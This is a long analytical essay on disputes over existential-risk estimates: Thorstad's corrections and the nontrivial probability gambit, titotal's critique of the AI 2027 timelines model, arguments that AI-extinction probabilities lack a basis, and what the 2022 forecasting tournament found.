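A reader of Thorstad's blog series, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, put numbers on the disagreement. Suppose humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in each of the next ten centuries, after which the risk drops to one in a million per century. With a billion people alive at any time, the long safe period would contain about 10^15 lives. Now suppose someone lowers this century's risk by one hundred-millionth of its value, from 10 per cent to very slightly less. Humanity still has to survive nine more dangerous centuries, so the average gain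 is

0.1 × 10^-8 × 0.9^9 × 10^15 ≈ 390,000 lives

The reader gave this picture of the future a probability of 5 per cent, which brings the expected number of lives saved to about 19,000. The reader's total was 70,000, but that does not follow from the stated assumptions. If the risk instead stayed at 10 per cent for ever, the same reduction would save about ten lives. So nearly all the value comes from a scenario that the reader considered unlikely.

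This happens because the expected length of the future is roughly 1/r centuries, which becomes enormous when r is tiny. Suppose someone is 99.9 per cent sure that the risk will always be 20 per cent per century, but allows a 0.1 per cent chance that it will soon be one in a million. The average length of the future is then

0.999 × 5 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 ≈ 1,005 centuries

A calculation that uses only the likely value gives five centuries. Thorstad's corrected costs therefore also have a weakness, because they use a point estimate of future risk. Sandberg and colleagues criticised point estimates in the Drake equation for a similar reason, although using a range of values there made an empty galaxy more likely, while here it makes the future longer on average.

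Ord used the same argument for the second mistake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure of a million years is roughly how long a typical species lasts. If humanity had even a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, this alone would bring the average to 1.25 million years. Ord was more interested in a point in one of Thorstad's footnotes. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the biological risk and the length of the future separately, but a world with more dangerous biology probably has a shorter future. Multiplying two separate averages is wrong if the quantities depend on each other, and Ord wished Thorstad had developed this point.

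Ord thought that the number of people a region can support was often a poor guide to its future population, but probably a better one than extending today's birth rates for millions of years. A 90 per cent chance of permanent decline and a 10 per cent chance of a population near the limit would reduce the expected number of future people by a factor of about ten. That correction would be large for most estimates, but it is small for a number as large as 10^16.

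### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad published a revised version, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), in the journal *Ethics*. A later forum post, *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, asked whether any leading supporter of existing work on extinction risk had formally answered him. One person replied that earlier work had already refuted every important argument Thorstad made, and pointed to asteroid monitoring as a project whose long-term benefits are easy to defend. Others objected that this did not help the case for spending on AI, where nobody has comparable data.

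The blogger Bentham's Bulldog's reply, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), starts from an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01 per cent chance of being right, the expected number is still 10^48, and lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 adds 10^28 expected lives. Even if Thorstad's corrections make this gain a hundred times smaller, it still far exceeds what any health charity can achieve.

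The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell made a related point about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance that the hypothesis is true makes survival very valuable on average, if survival would be enormously valuable in that case. Nobody therefore has to prove the hypothesis or even think it probable.

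Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, called this move the nontrivial probability gambit. Someone who uses it gives a disputed claim a modest probability without much new evidence, then relies on the size of the future to justify the conclusion. He had three main objections.

He first pointed out that anyone can invent scenarios with enormous stakes. His example was a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. Its probability could be below 10^-100, and nobody would accept 1 per cent as a cautious starting point. So people have to argue about how plausible a scenario is before its stakes can count.

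Thorstad also argued that the time of perils hypothesis combines four strong claims: extinction risk is very high today, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century; it will fall within a few centuries; it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more; and it will then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception. This is a specific criticism of the "1 per cent", which has to be the probability that all four claims are true. If each claim had a 10 per cent chance given the ones before it, the hypothesis would have a probability of one in 10,000. But the final claim could deserve much more than 10 per cent, because if humanity found a way to make extinction 10,000 times less likely, such as settling many distant planets, that safety might well last.

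His third objection was that repeating the gambit quickly shrinks the value, because each 1 per cent divides it by a hundred. Four uses reduce Bostrom's hundred million lives to one. Bentham's Bulldog can repeat it more times because he starts with a much larger number, and he adds that even a one in a trillion chance of a still larger future would raise the average further. That argument is hard to distinguish from Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger keeps adding zeros to the reward he promises.

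Yetter-Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and had chosen 1 per cent as an illustration for people who already found it reasonable. He also said that Thorstad, in an earlier paper, had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" as though that were enough to dismiss it. Yetter-Chappell did not think the carols were remotely as credible as the time of perils. Another commenter thought the real dispute was whether the time of perils deserves a very low probability, and would probably side with Yetter-Chappell if "very low" meant below about one in 10,000.

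Suppose there is a probability q that the risk almost disappears after this century and humanity lasts for the million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. The cost per life-year is then roughly their original figure divided by q. To match the $100 benchmark, q has to be between about 0.1 and 0.5 per cent in the first row of the table and between 18 and 50 per cent in the third. In the second row it has to be at least 31 per cent, and for the lowest estimates of biological risk no probability is high enough. A 1 per cent chance is therefore more than enough in the first row but far too low in the other two. If humanity lasts a billion years instead, the required probabilities are a thousand times smaller, and 1 per cent is enough for all but the very lowest risks.

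By this stage the argument had shifted mainly to whether people should act on an average when an unlikely scenario supplies nearly all of it, and away from steps that Bostrom or Millett and Snyder-Beattie had got wrong. Ord had anticipated this in 2023, when he suggested that a better criticism would accept the estimates as averages and question whether averages are the right guide in such cases. That objection would apply to a class of calculations, and Thorstad's corrections are a good way to show that a particular calculation belongs to it.

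Thorstad also argued more generally that if people overlooked three important considerations, they have probably overlooked others, so everyone should trust such models less. The user who asked about formal responses pointed out that Thorstad had probably not searched as hard for omissions that make the estimates too low. His list therefore supports wider uncertainty better than it supports a lower value.

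### How the AI 2027 model worked

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in 2025. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and then transforms the economy within a year or two. None of the authors thought 2027 was the middle of the range of likely dates, but they considered it plausible and published computer models to support it. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks.

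*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published by titotal on 19 June 2025, examined only the project's forecast of when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. titotal is a computational physicist and claimed no expertise in AI.

The simpler of the two models uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The best AI at the start of the forecast had a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent reliability. The forecasters guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need and how quickly horizons double, then calculated when such a coder would arrive. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, chose a horizon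 of ten years of work, while a colleague chose six weeks.

This is a Fermi calculation with two main factors, the number of doublings and the time each one takes. Going from 15 minutes to six weeks of work takes about ten doublings, which at 4.5 months each is 45 months. The forecasters put about 40 per cent probability on this steady doubling and another 40 per cent on a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. They then shortened the time further because they expected AI to speed up AI research, and repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn values.

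### What titotal found

titotal concentrated on the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes nine tenths as long, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months

The total time never exceeds 45 months, however many doublings are needed. After that the curve gives an infinite time horizon. The forecast therefore depends very little on where AI starts or how good it has to become. The table compares the two curves before any allowance for faster research.

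| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 weeks of work | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years of work | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 6 weeks of work | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |

A Reddit user tried the last starting point in the published code. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved out to 2035 because the simulation also included other curves.

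The original model's results depended heavily on how much shorter each doubling time was than the last, yet the model fixed this reduction at exactly 10 per cent, with no uncertainty. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, and they matched it about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of only a few months in the same year. The eleven data points could not show which curve was right.

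One of the forecasters' arguments for the curve was that going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks might take fewer new skills than going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. titotal found this doubtful, because today's AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects. Another was that companies had started releasing their models sooner after training them. titotal showed that, if this mattered at all, it made recent progress look faster than it was, and so counted against the curve.

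titotal found problems in the forecasters' preferred model too. It starts from the date when AI will match the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The forecasters fitted a curve to past scores to predict this date, but the simulation used dates that they had chosen themselves. It then added their guesses for the time AI would need to overcome several further obstacles. In one of these guesses they assumed that time horizons would double every three months, although on the superexponential curve their own model had the doubling time down to 1.2 months by then.

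The project had also widely shared a misleading graph. It appeared to show METR's data following AI 2027's prediction, but the curve did not come from the model. In the caption, each doubling got 15 per cent easier, not 10. The forecasters had left out the two earliest AI systems, which fitted the curve badly.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland checked titotal's draft for factual errors before publication. He compared the graph with real runs of the simulation and agreed that the graph did not represent the model. He also dropped the argument about faster releases and promised to explain where the RE-Bench dates came from. He and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes.

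Lifland and Kokotajlo kept the superexponential curve. They argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, so progress should accelerate at some point. titotal replied that the curve would eventually take AI from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could possibly change so much in that time. They conceded that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible.

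They also defended the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. titotal had complained that they simply assumed a maximum score well above the best human's, and that a fit without this assumption suggested AI had almost stopped improving. They rightly answered that such a fit must be wrong, because it put the maximum at 0.5 when people had already written solutions that scored 1.0.

Lifland and Kokotajlo at first doubted that the criticism would move their overall median much, but later edited their reply to say that it might. The forecasters gave a fuller answer in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, where they said that the main correction would have moved the median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. They still denied that the model was "bad". Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, a change he attributed to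 corrections to the model.

Some of the changes came before titotal's critique. Lifland had released a new version of the model that allowed for uncertainty about the 10 per cent and gave medians of 2029 and 2030, and Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, attributed Kokotajlo's move to events since AI 2027 was published. Lifland attributed much of it to the group's own modelling.

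The curve was still hard to test in 2026. After 18 months, steady doubling would have taken the time horizon from 15 minutes to 4 hours, and the superexponential curve would have taken it to about 7 hours. Measurement error could easily hide a difference of less than a factor of two. In an April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, whereas the curve implied about 3.3 months after a year. This is only slight evidence against the curve, because the estimate also reflects slower progress in earlier months. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours at 50 per cent reliability, so better evidence may require harder tasks. AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026) still covered when time horizons become infinite.

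### Why the forecast moved more than the value of survival

titotal's corrections could change the forecast because its median depended on the parts he criticised. If someone gives the superexponential curve less weight, more of the simulated dates fall later, and the median moves with them. An average such as Bostrom's behaves differently. Its largest contribution comes from the rare case in which humanity becomes almost perfectly safe, so correcting the likely cases leaves it nearly unchanged. Someone who wants to move it has to lower the probability of the rare case itself, and neither Thorstad nor his opponents have much data about that.

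titotal's criticism also became more general towards the end. He drew six curves that one could defend with plausible arguments, and their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. He declined to offer a forecast of his own and advised people to make plans that would work under many different futures. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that theirs was probably the least bad model available and challenged others to do better. One commenter objected that being the least bad forecast does not make a forecast good.

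Mowshowitz praised titotal's effort but thought he sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. He also wished titotal had left the word "bad" out of his title. Ord had similarly objected to Thorstad's title. He thought Thorstad had shown that some assumptions were questionable, but that calling them "mistakes" was a little insulting and distracted from the content. In both cases, opponents found the critic's specific points easier to accept than his overall verdict.

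Thorstad's calculations fit on a few lines, so readers could check them quickly and spend their time on the assumptions. To check the AI 2027 timelines, titotal had to read about 300 lines of code, reconstruct equations that the forecasters had not written down and draw about a dozen graphs. His article was almost as long as the explanation it criticised, and he spent weeks asking the group about its misleading graph. He also wrongly accused the forecasters of leaving the RE-Bench dates out of their write-up, which gave them in a table, and he apologised.

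Few readers will do this much work. One reader, who later defended the use of such forecasts in the reply *The practical value of flawed models*, had also tried out the code before the critique appeared. He set the probability of the superexponential curve to about zero because it looked suspicious, but missed several of the other faults. Even when the code is public, an interested reader could easily miss the wrong factor. Still, without the code, titotal could not have shown that the simulation ignored the curve fitted to RE-Bench.

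## The objection that probabilities of AI extinction have no basis

Unlike the AI 2027 forecasters, many people who state a probability that AI will wipe out humanity publish no calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for such a number and that governments should not rely on one. They don't mind people making these forecasts for research or private decisions, but they object to using them to justify laws, such as limits on releasing AI models for anyone to download. Such a law burdens some people, and a government that justifies it with a probability should be able to explain where the probability came from.

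### Three ways to back up a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasters can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. They can point to past frequencies, work out the probability from a theory, or ask people to trust their judgement.

Past frequencies work well for car insurance. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a somewhat different group might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For AI, people have suggested looking at animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

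Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to AI extinction but agrees that past frequencies do not settle the matter. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he notes that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since the start of farming killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0 per cent. But about a dozen times, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, which by his account always wiped out its predecessor. That suggests a risk of about 100 per cent. Anyone who prefers one comparison has to argue for it on other grounds.

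Even plentiful data may not give a probability of extinction a sound basis. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the numbers of deaths follow a power law. Extending the curve to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because it extends the curve seven orders of magnitude beyond data that cover only three. The exponent, which sets the steepness of the curve, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

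A theory can make such an extension trustworthy. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. They use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probabilities because asteroids are a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it. Some forecasters, such as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, compare the computing needs of AI with those of the human brain, but even a correct comparison would not show whether people will lose control of AI.

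The remaining possible basis is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons people gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise held in 2022, and found the kind of speculation that anyone might engage in. For example, AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to give up control, or it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Hardly anyone had used a quantitative model.

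### Whether a good record would help

A forecaster's good record may not be enough reason to trust a number he can't explain, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of someone who is excellent at predicting elections and announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They say we would not believe him.

They also argue that a forecaster's track record cannot show whether they habitually overestimate the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with the true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does too, except that they say 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million questions before the first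 had a 95 per cent chance of outscoring the second.

The number is this large because only one question in a hundred in their comparison is about an event with a probability below 1 per cent, and because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference in skill. About 100,000 questions are enough if both forecasters answer the same ones, and about 1,000 if all of them are about events below 1 per cent. Detecting a gross exaggeration takes even fewer. If someone gives a probability of 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose real probability is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. The chance of that would be only 5 per cent if the 1 per cent figure were right. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates the probability of rare events by asking about a lot of them. They still wouldn't know whether the results apply to AI,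 so the example of the aliens is the stronger argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published probabilities are too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to forecasters who call an event impossible and then see it happen, so unsure forecasters have a reason to choose a number towards the top of their range. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because the probability of a one-off event is the average of the probabilities a forecaster considers equally likely. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 per cent should therefore say about 5 per cent.

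They set aside reasons why the probabilities might be too low, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a reasonable view about who has to justify a law, but it is not evidence that the risk is small.

### What the objection leaves alone

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a class of estimates: they claim that the existing probabilities of AI extinction are unreliable, though they allow that this could change. Their objection doesn't apply to estimates about asteroids, or about elections, where forecasters can build up a record. They would even like governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, such as effects on jobs or results on realistic tests. They also say they largely agree with Alexander that a one-off event can have a probability.

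One reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty about the risk also applies to arguments against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what increases it. They advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader wanted to add that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

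Another reader raised a problem that would remain even if every forecaster were accurate. To know how much a policy would reduce the risk, a government has to compare the risk with and without it. For asteroids, the natural starting point is a world in which nobody tries to deflect them, but AI has no such starting point because companies make their systems more controllable even without a policy, in order to sell them. A forecast of 3 per cent may already include the effect of safety work and laws that the forecaster expects. If it does, someone who reads it as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk.

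### Masrani's wider claim

Vaden Masrani, who works on statistical methods for machine learning, objects to far more than probabilities of AI extinction. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, one of a series of letters to a defender of such estimates called Mauricio, he argues that calculating with probabilities is legitimate only if they come from data. He bases part of his case on an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper:

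1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict what people will discover, since anyone who could would already know it.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Masrani thinks this also rules out probabilities, because giving AI catastrophe a probability of 10 per cent, as Toby Ord does, would require assigning probabilities to ideas that nobody has had yet. Popper's argument allows predictions that are conditional on something else happening. In a later letter, *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani also exempts comets and volcanic eruptions, because they presumably happen regardless of what people learn.

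His claim would rule out many other probability estimates. He says that a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years has no objective probability, since those ten years will happen only once. Any election or invention also happens only once. We would have to reject the odds from the betting markets that judged Trump's chances better than Silver did. We might also have to reject the NASA engineers' rough estimate of the Shuttle's risk, which proved far better than the managers' figure. Nor could we say that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, since that is also a claim about probability.

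Popper is right that nobody can know the content of a future discovery, but forecasters often don't need to. Someone can reasonably expect better batteries in ten years without knowing how they will work. Mauricio also pointed out that the best forecasters predict political events much better than chance. Masrani answers that a good record is evidence about the forecaster, not about the future. Alexander called 37 predictions for 2019 80 per cent likely, and 31 of them were right, but Masrani says we could have learned the same thing about Alexander from a pub quiz.

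Yet someone who has to make a decision wants to know how often Alexander is right when he says 80 per cent, and his record shows this. Masrani himself accepts that we can trust Alexander's stated confidence. The record is much less useful for a question unlike any Alexander has answered before. But that is Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, and accepting it doesn't require giving up every probability that isn't based on a measurement.

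### Whether a decision implies a probability

Alexander's best-known reply, which Masrani quotes, is a story about a president who learns that an alien spacecraft will land within a day. The president has no model of what aliens do, but he will still put the army on alert rather than the nation's banana plantations. Alexander says this implies a judgement about probability, namely that the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

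Masrani replies that the president can decide by criticism. The president thinks of several options, looks for faults in each, asks his advisers to find more, and repeats this until one option is left. Masrani says this is how people really decide, and that it helps them find new options. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested going part-time or taking leave, which a calculation comparing "quit" with "stay" would have missed. Criticism can replace the numbers, but it still requires judging some outcomes more likely than others, as the president does when he rejects the banana plan because it won't accomplish anything.

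However, a decision reveals much less than an exact probability. In an invented example, extinction counts as a loss of a million units. A cheap measure costs 50 units and removes a fifth of the risk, while a strict limit on AI development costs 20,000 and removes four fifths. The table gives each policy's cost plus the average loss from the remaining risk.

| Risk of extinction | Do nothing | Cheap measure | Strict limit |
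|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 58 | 20,002 |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 3,090 | 20,760 |
| 3% | 30,000 | 24,050 | 26,000 |
| 12% | 120,000 | 96,050 | 44,000 |

The cheap measure is best whenever the risk is between 0.025 and about 3.3 per cent. A government that chooses it acts as though the risk is in that range, but does not need to decide between 0.38 and 3 per cent. Alexander is therefore right that the choice implies something about probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government often does not need a precise figure.

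A commenter on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay about using explicit probabilities to make decisions, recommends robust decision making, which looks for options that do acceptably well under many different assumptions. One such rule compares how far each policy could fall short of the best alternative and picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall. In the table, the cheap measure can be worse by up to 52,050 units, if the risk is 12 per cent, and the strict limit by up to 19,992, if the risk is 0.001 per cent. The rule therefore favours the strict limit, the kind of policy that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. If we delete the last row, it favours the cheap measure. A government can follow this rule without saying how likely each row is, but it has to decide which rows are plausible enough to include, and people disagree about that for the same reasons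 they disagree about the probability.

### Very low numbers and the assumption of safety

Some people dismiss AI risk as a one-in-a-million chance. On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander argued that anyone who says this is claiming to know an enormous amount. In experiments, people who put their chance of being wrong at one in a million were wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Someone who is this sure that there will be no superintelligent AI within a century should be able to fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace* with similar predictions about technology and make only one mistake.

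He also showed how easily overlooking one route can undermine such a number. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that scientists learn to engineer people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and a 1 per cent chance that those people then invent human-level AI. The probability by this route alone is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than one in a million.

Alexander admitted that the experiments used true-or-false questions. Anyone can safely say that a particular lottery ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, because we have a good model of lotteries. titotal gives an example of someone setting a probability too high out of ignorance. A man who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He says 5 per cent, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The best scientific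 estimate is about one in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Ignorance is therefore a poor reason for choosing either 5 per cent or one in a million.

Alexander's argument works best against his commenter's claim that human-level AI had a one in a million chance of arriving within a century. Experts in the field put that chance above 70 per cent. The argument works less well against a low probability of extinction, because a person can expect powerful AI and still have reasons to think that humanity would survive it. It does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, because they offer no number of their own.

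The economist Tyler Cowen made a different argument from uncertainty. He wrote that nobody had foreseen the effects of the printing press and nobody can foresee those of AI. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI, since extinction is one distant possibility among many. Alexander called this the safe uncertainty fallacy. If a starship a hundred miles long were approaching the Earth, he argued, we would have no idea what would happen, but we would not conclude that we were safe. Nor could we list a hundred things the aliens might do, with killing us as only one of them, and put the risk at 1 per cent.

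This is a good reply to Cowen, but Alexander then says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. That also counts possibilities, but lists two instead of a hundred. If we divide "AI does not destroy the world" into "AI transforms the world" and "AI changes little", the same reasoning gives "AI destroys the world" a probability of one in three. In *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Alexander says that nobody is really so ignorant. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He weighs such considerations and states a number because "20 per cent" is clearer than "fairly unlikely". His own number was 33 per cent in the first post and 20 per cent by 2100 in the second. Neither post includes a calculation, so although the numbers make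 his view clear, they give a government little reason to share it.

### What the tournament found

The tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss was an attempt to get better estimates. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people whose short-term predictions had been unusually accurate. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for written arguments that helped others predict well. Because it could not reward anyone after human extinction, it scored the long-range forecasts by how well participants predicted one another's answers.

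According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table shows the range of answers for extinction caused by AI.

| | A quarter gave less than | Median | A quarter gave more than |
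|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion, although both had an incentive to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed because they ran little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast about the distant future. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

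Participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on the institute's announcement. One often waited more than a week for a response, had forgotten the subject by then, and found most other people's notes hasty and hard to read. Another wished there had been live conversation. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. A better discussion might have changed more minds, but Narayanan and Kapoor cite a follow-up study that traced many of the disagreements to fundamental differences in how people see the world, which suggests that it would not have been enough.

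The experts were not a random sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion about who makes such forecasts, though it gives more reason to doubt the experts' estimate of 3 per cent than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

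### How accurate the forecasters have been

The organisers knew that a tournament was not well suited to this purpose. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on existential risks comes slowly and that good substitutes for the long-run outcomes are hard to find. One of the organisers' hopes was that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts deserved more trust.

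By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

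Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four tests of it, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did, and hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

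The institute found no significant relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so we cannot yet use the record to choose between 3 and 0.38 per cent. But there were only 38 questions, and many were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

The mistakes about AI progress give only weak support to the experts' higher figure. Suppose a superforecaster put the chance of very powerful AI by 2100 at 50 per cent and the chance that it then kills everyone at 0.76 per cent, which gives 0.38 per cent overall. If he became certain that powerful AI was coming, his total would only double, to 0.76 per cent, a quarter of the experts' median. Most of the gap would have to come from what he thinks powerful AI would do, and scores in mathematics competitions are little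 evidence of what it would do.

Forecasts of AI progress over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on another survey, in which the median forecast was that AI would score 40 per cent on a very hard mathematics test. The actual score was 40.7 per cent. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the score was 72.6 per cent. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast of 62 per cent was 20 points too low.

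In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on its short-run questions. People can measure forecasting skill well when answers arrive within months. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to use forecasts of milestones, and makes the lack of such a test for extinction more obvious.

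### Why the answers differ so much

When researchers asked AI experts about the chance of extinction within five years, the answers ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten. titotal offers eight reasons for such differences. One is that the available data rarely cover the events that matter, as with terrorism. Another is that people avoid low numbers to seem humble, as with the volcano. A third is that people make up numbers when they have little information. A fourth is that a probability has no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong the guess can be. But the chance of an extinction could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

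His fifth reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or would normally expect. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median was 5 per cent for extinction from any cause and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, it first gave people examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI, a 600,000-fold drop in the AI figure.

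This is the best evidence that some of these numbers have almost no basis. But it concerns the general public, and the follow-up changed both the examples and the format at the same time. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. A critic replied that the drop was six orders of magnitude, so the effect on these groups could be much smaller and still be very large.

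The last three reasons are errors that compound over several steps, other biases, and groupthink. If a well-known thinker's early guess is 5 per cent, others may give similar estimates, and people may then mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Not all of his reasons point in the same direction. People who have seen films about killer robots may overestimate the risk from AI, but people also tend to assume that the future will resemble the past, which makes them underestimate disasters. Estimates that differ by a factor of a billion cannot all be right, but the difference alone doesn't show that the high ones are wrong.

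### Criticising Ord's one in ten

If probabilities of AI extinction had no basis, a critic would have nothing specific to attack. In 2011 multifoliaterose made a similar point about existential risk in general, calling the factors unfalsifiable. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) are a useful test because he is one of the most cited people in the field. The table compares three of them with the superforecasters' medians. Ord's figures cover a hundred years and include permanent disasters that some people survive, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing.

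| Threat | Ord, existential risk over a century | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Engineered diseases | 3% | 0.01% |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |

They nearly agree about nuclear war, but differ by a factor of 26 about AI and 300 about engineered diseases. If disagreement is a sign that estimates have no basis, the objection applies even more strongly to engineered diseases than to AI.

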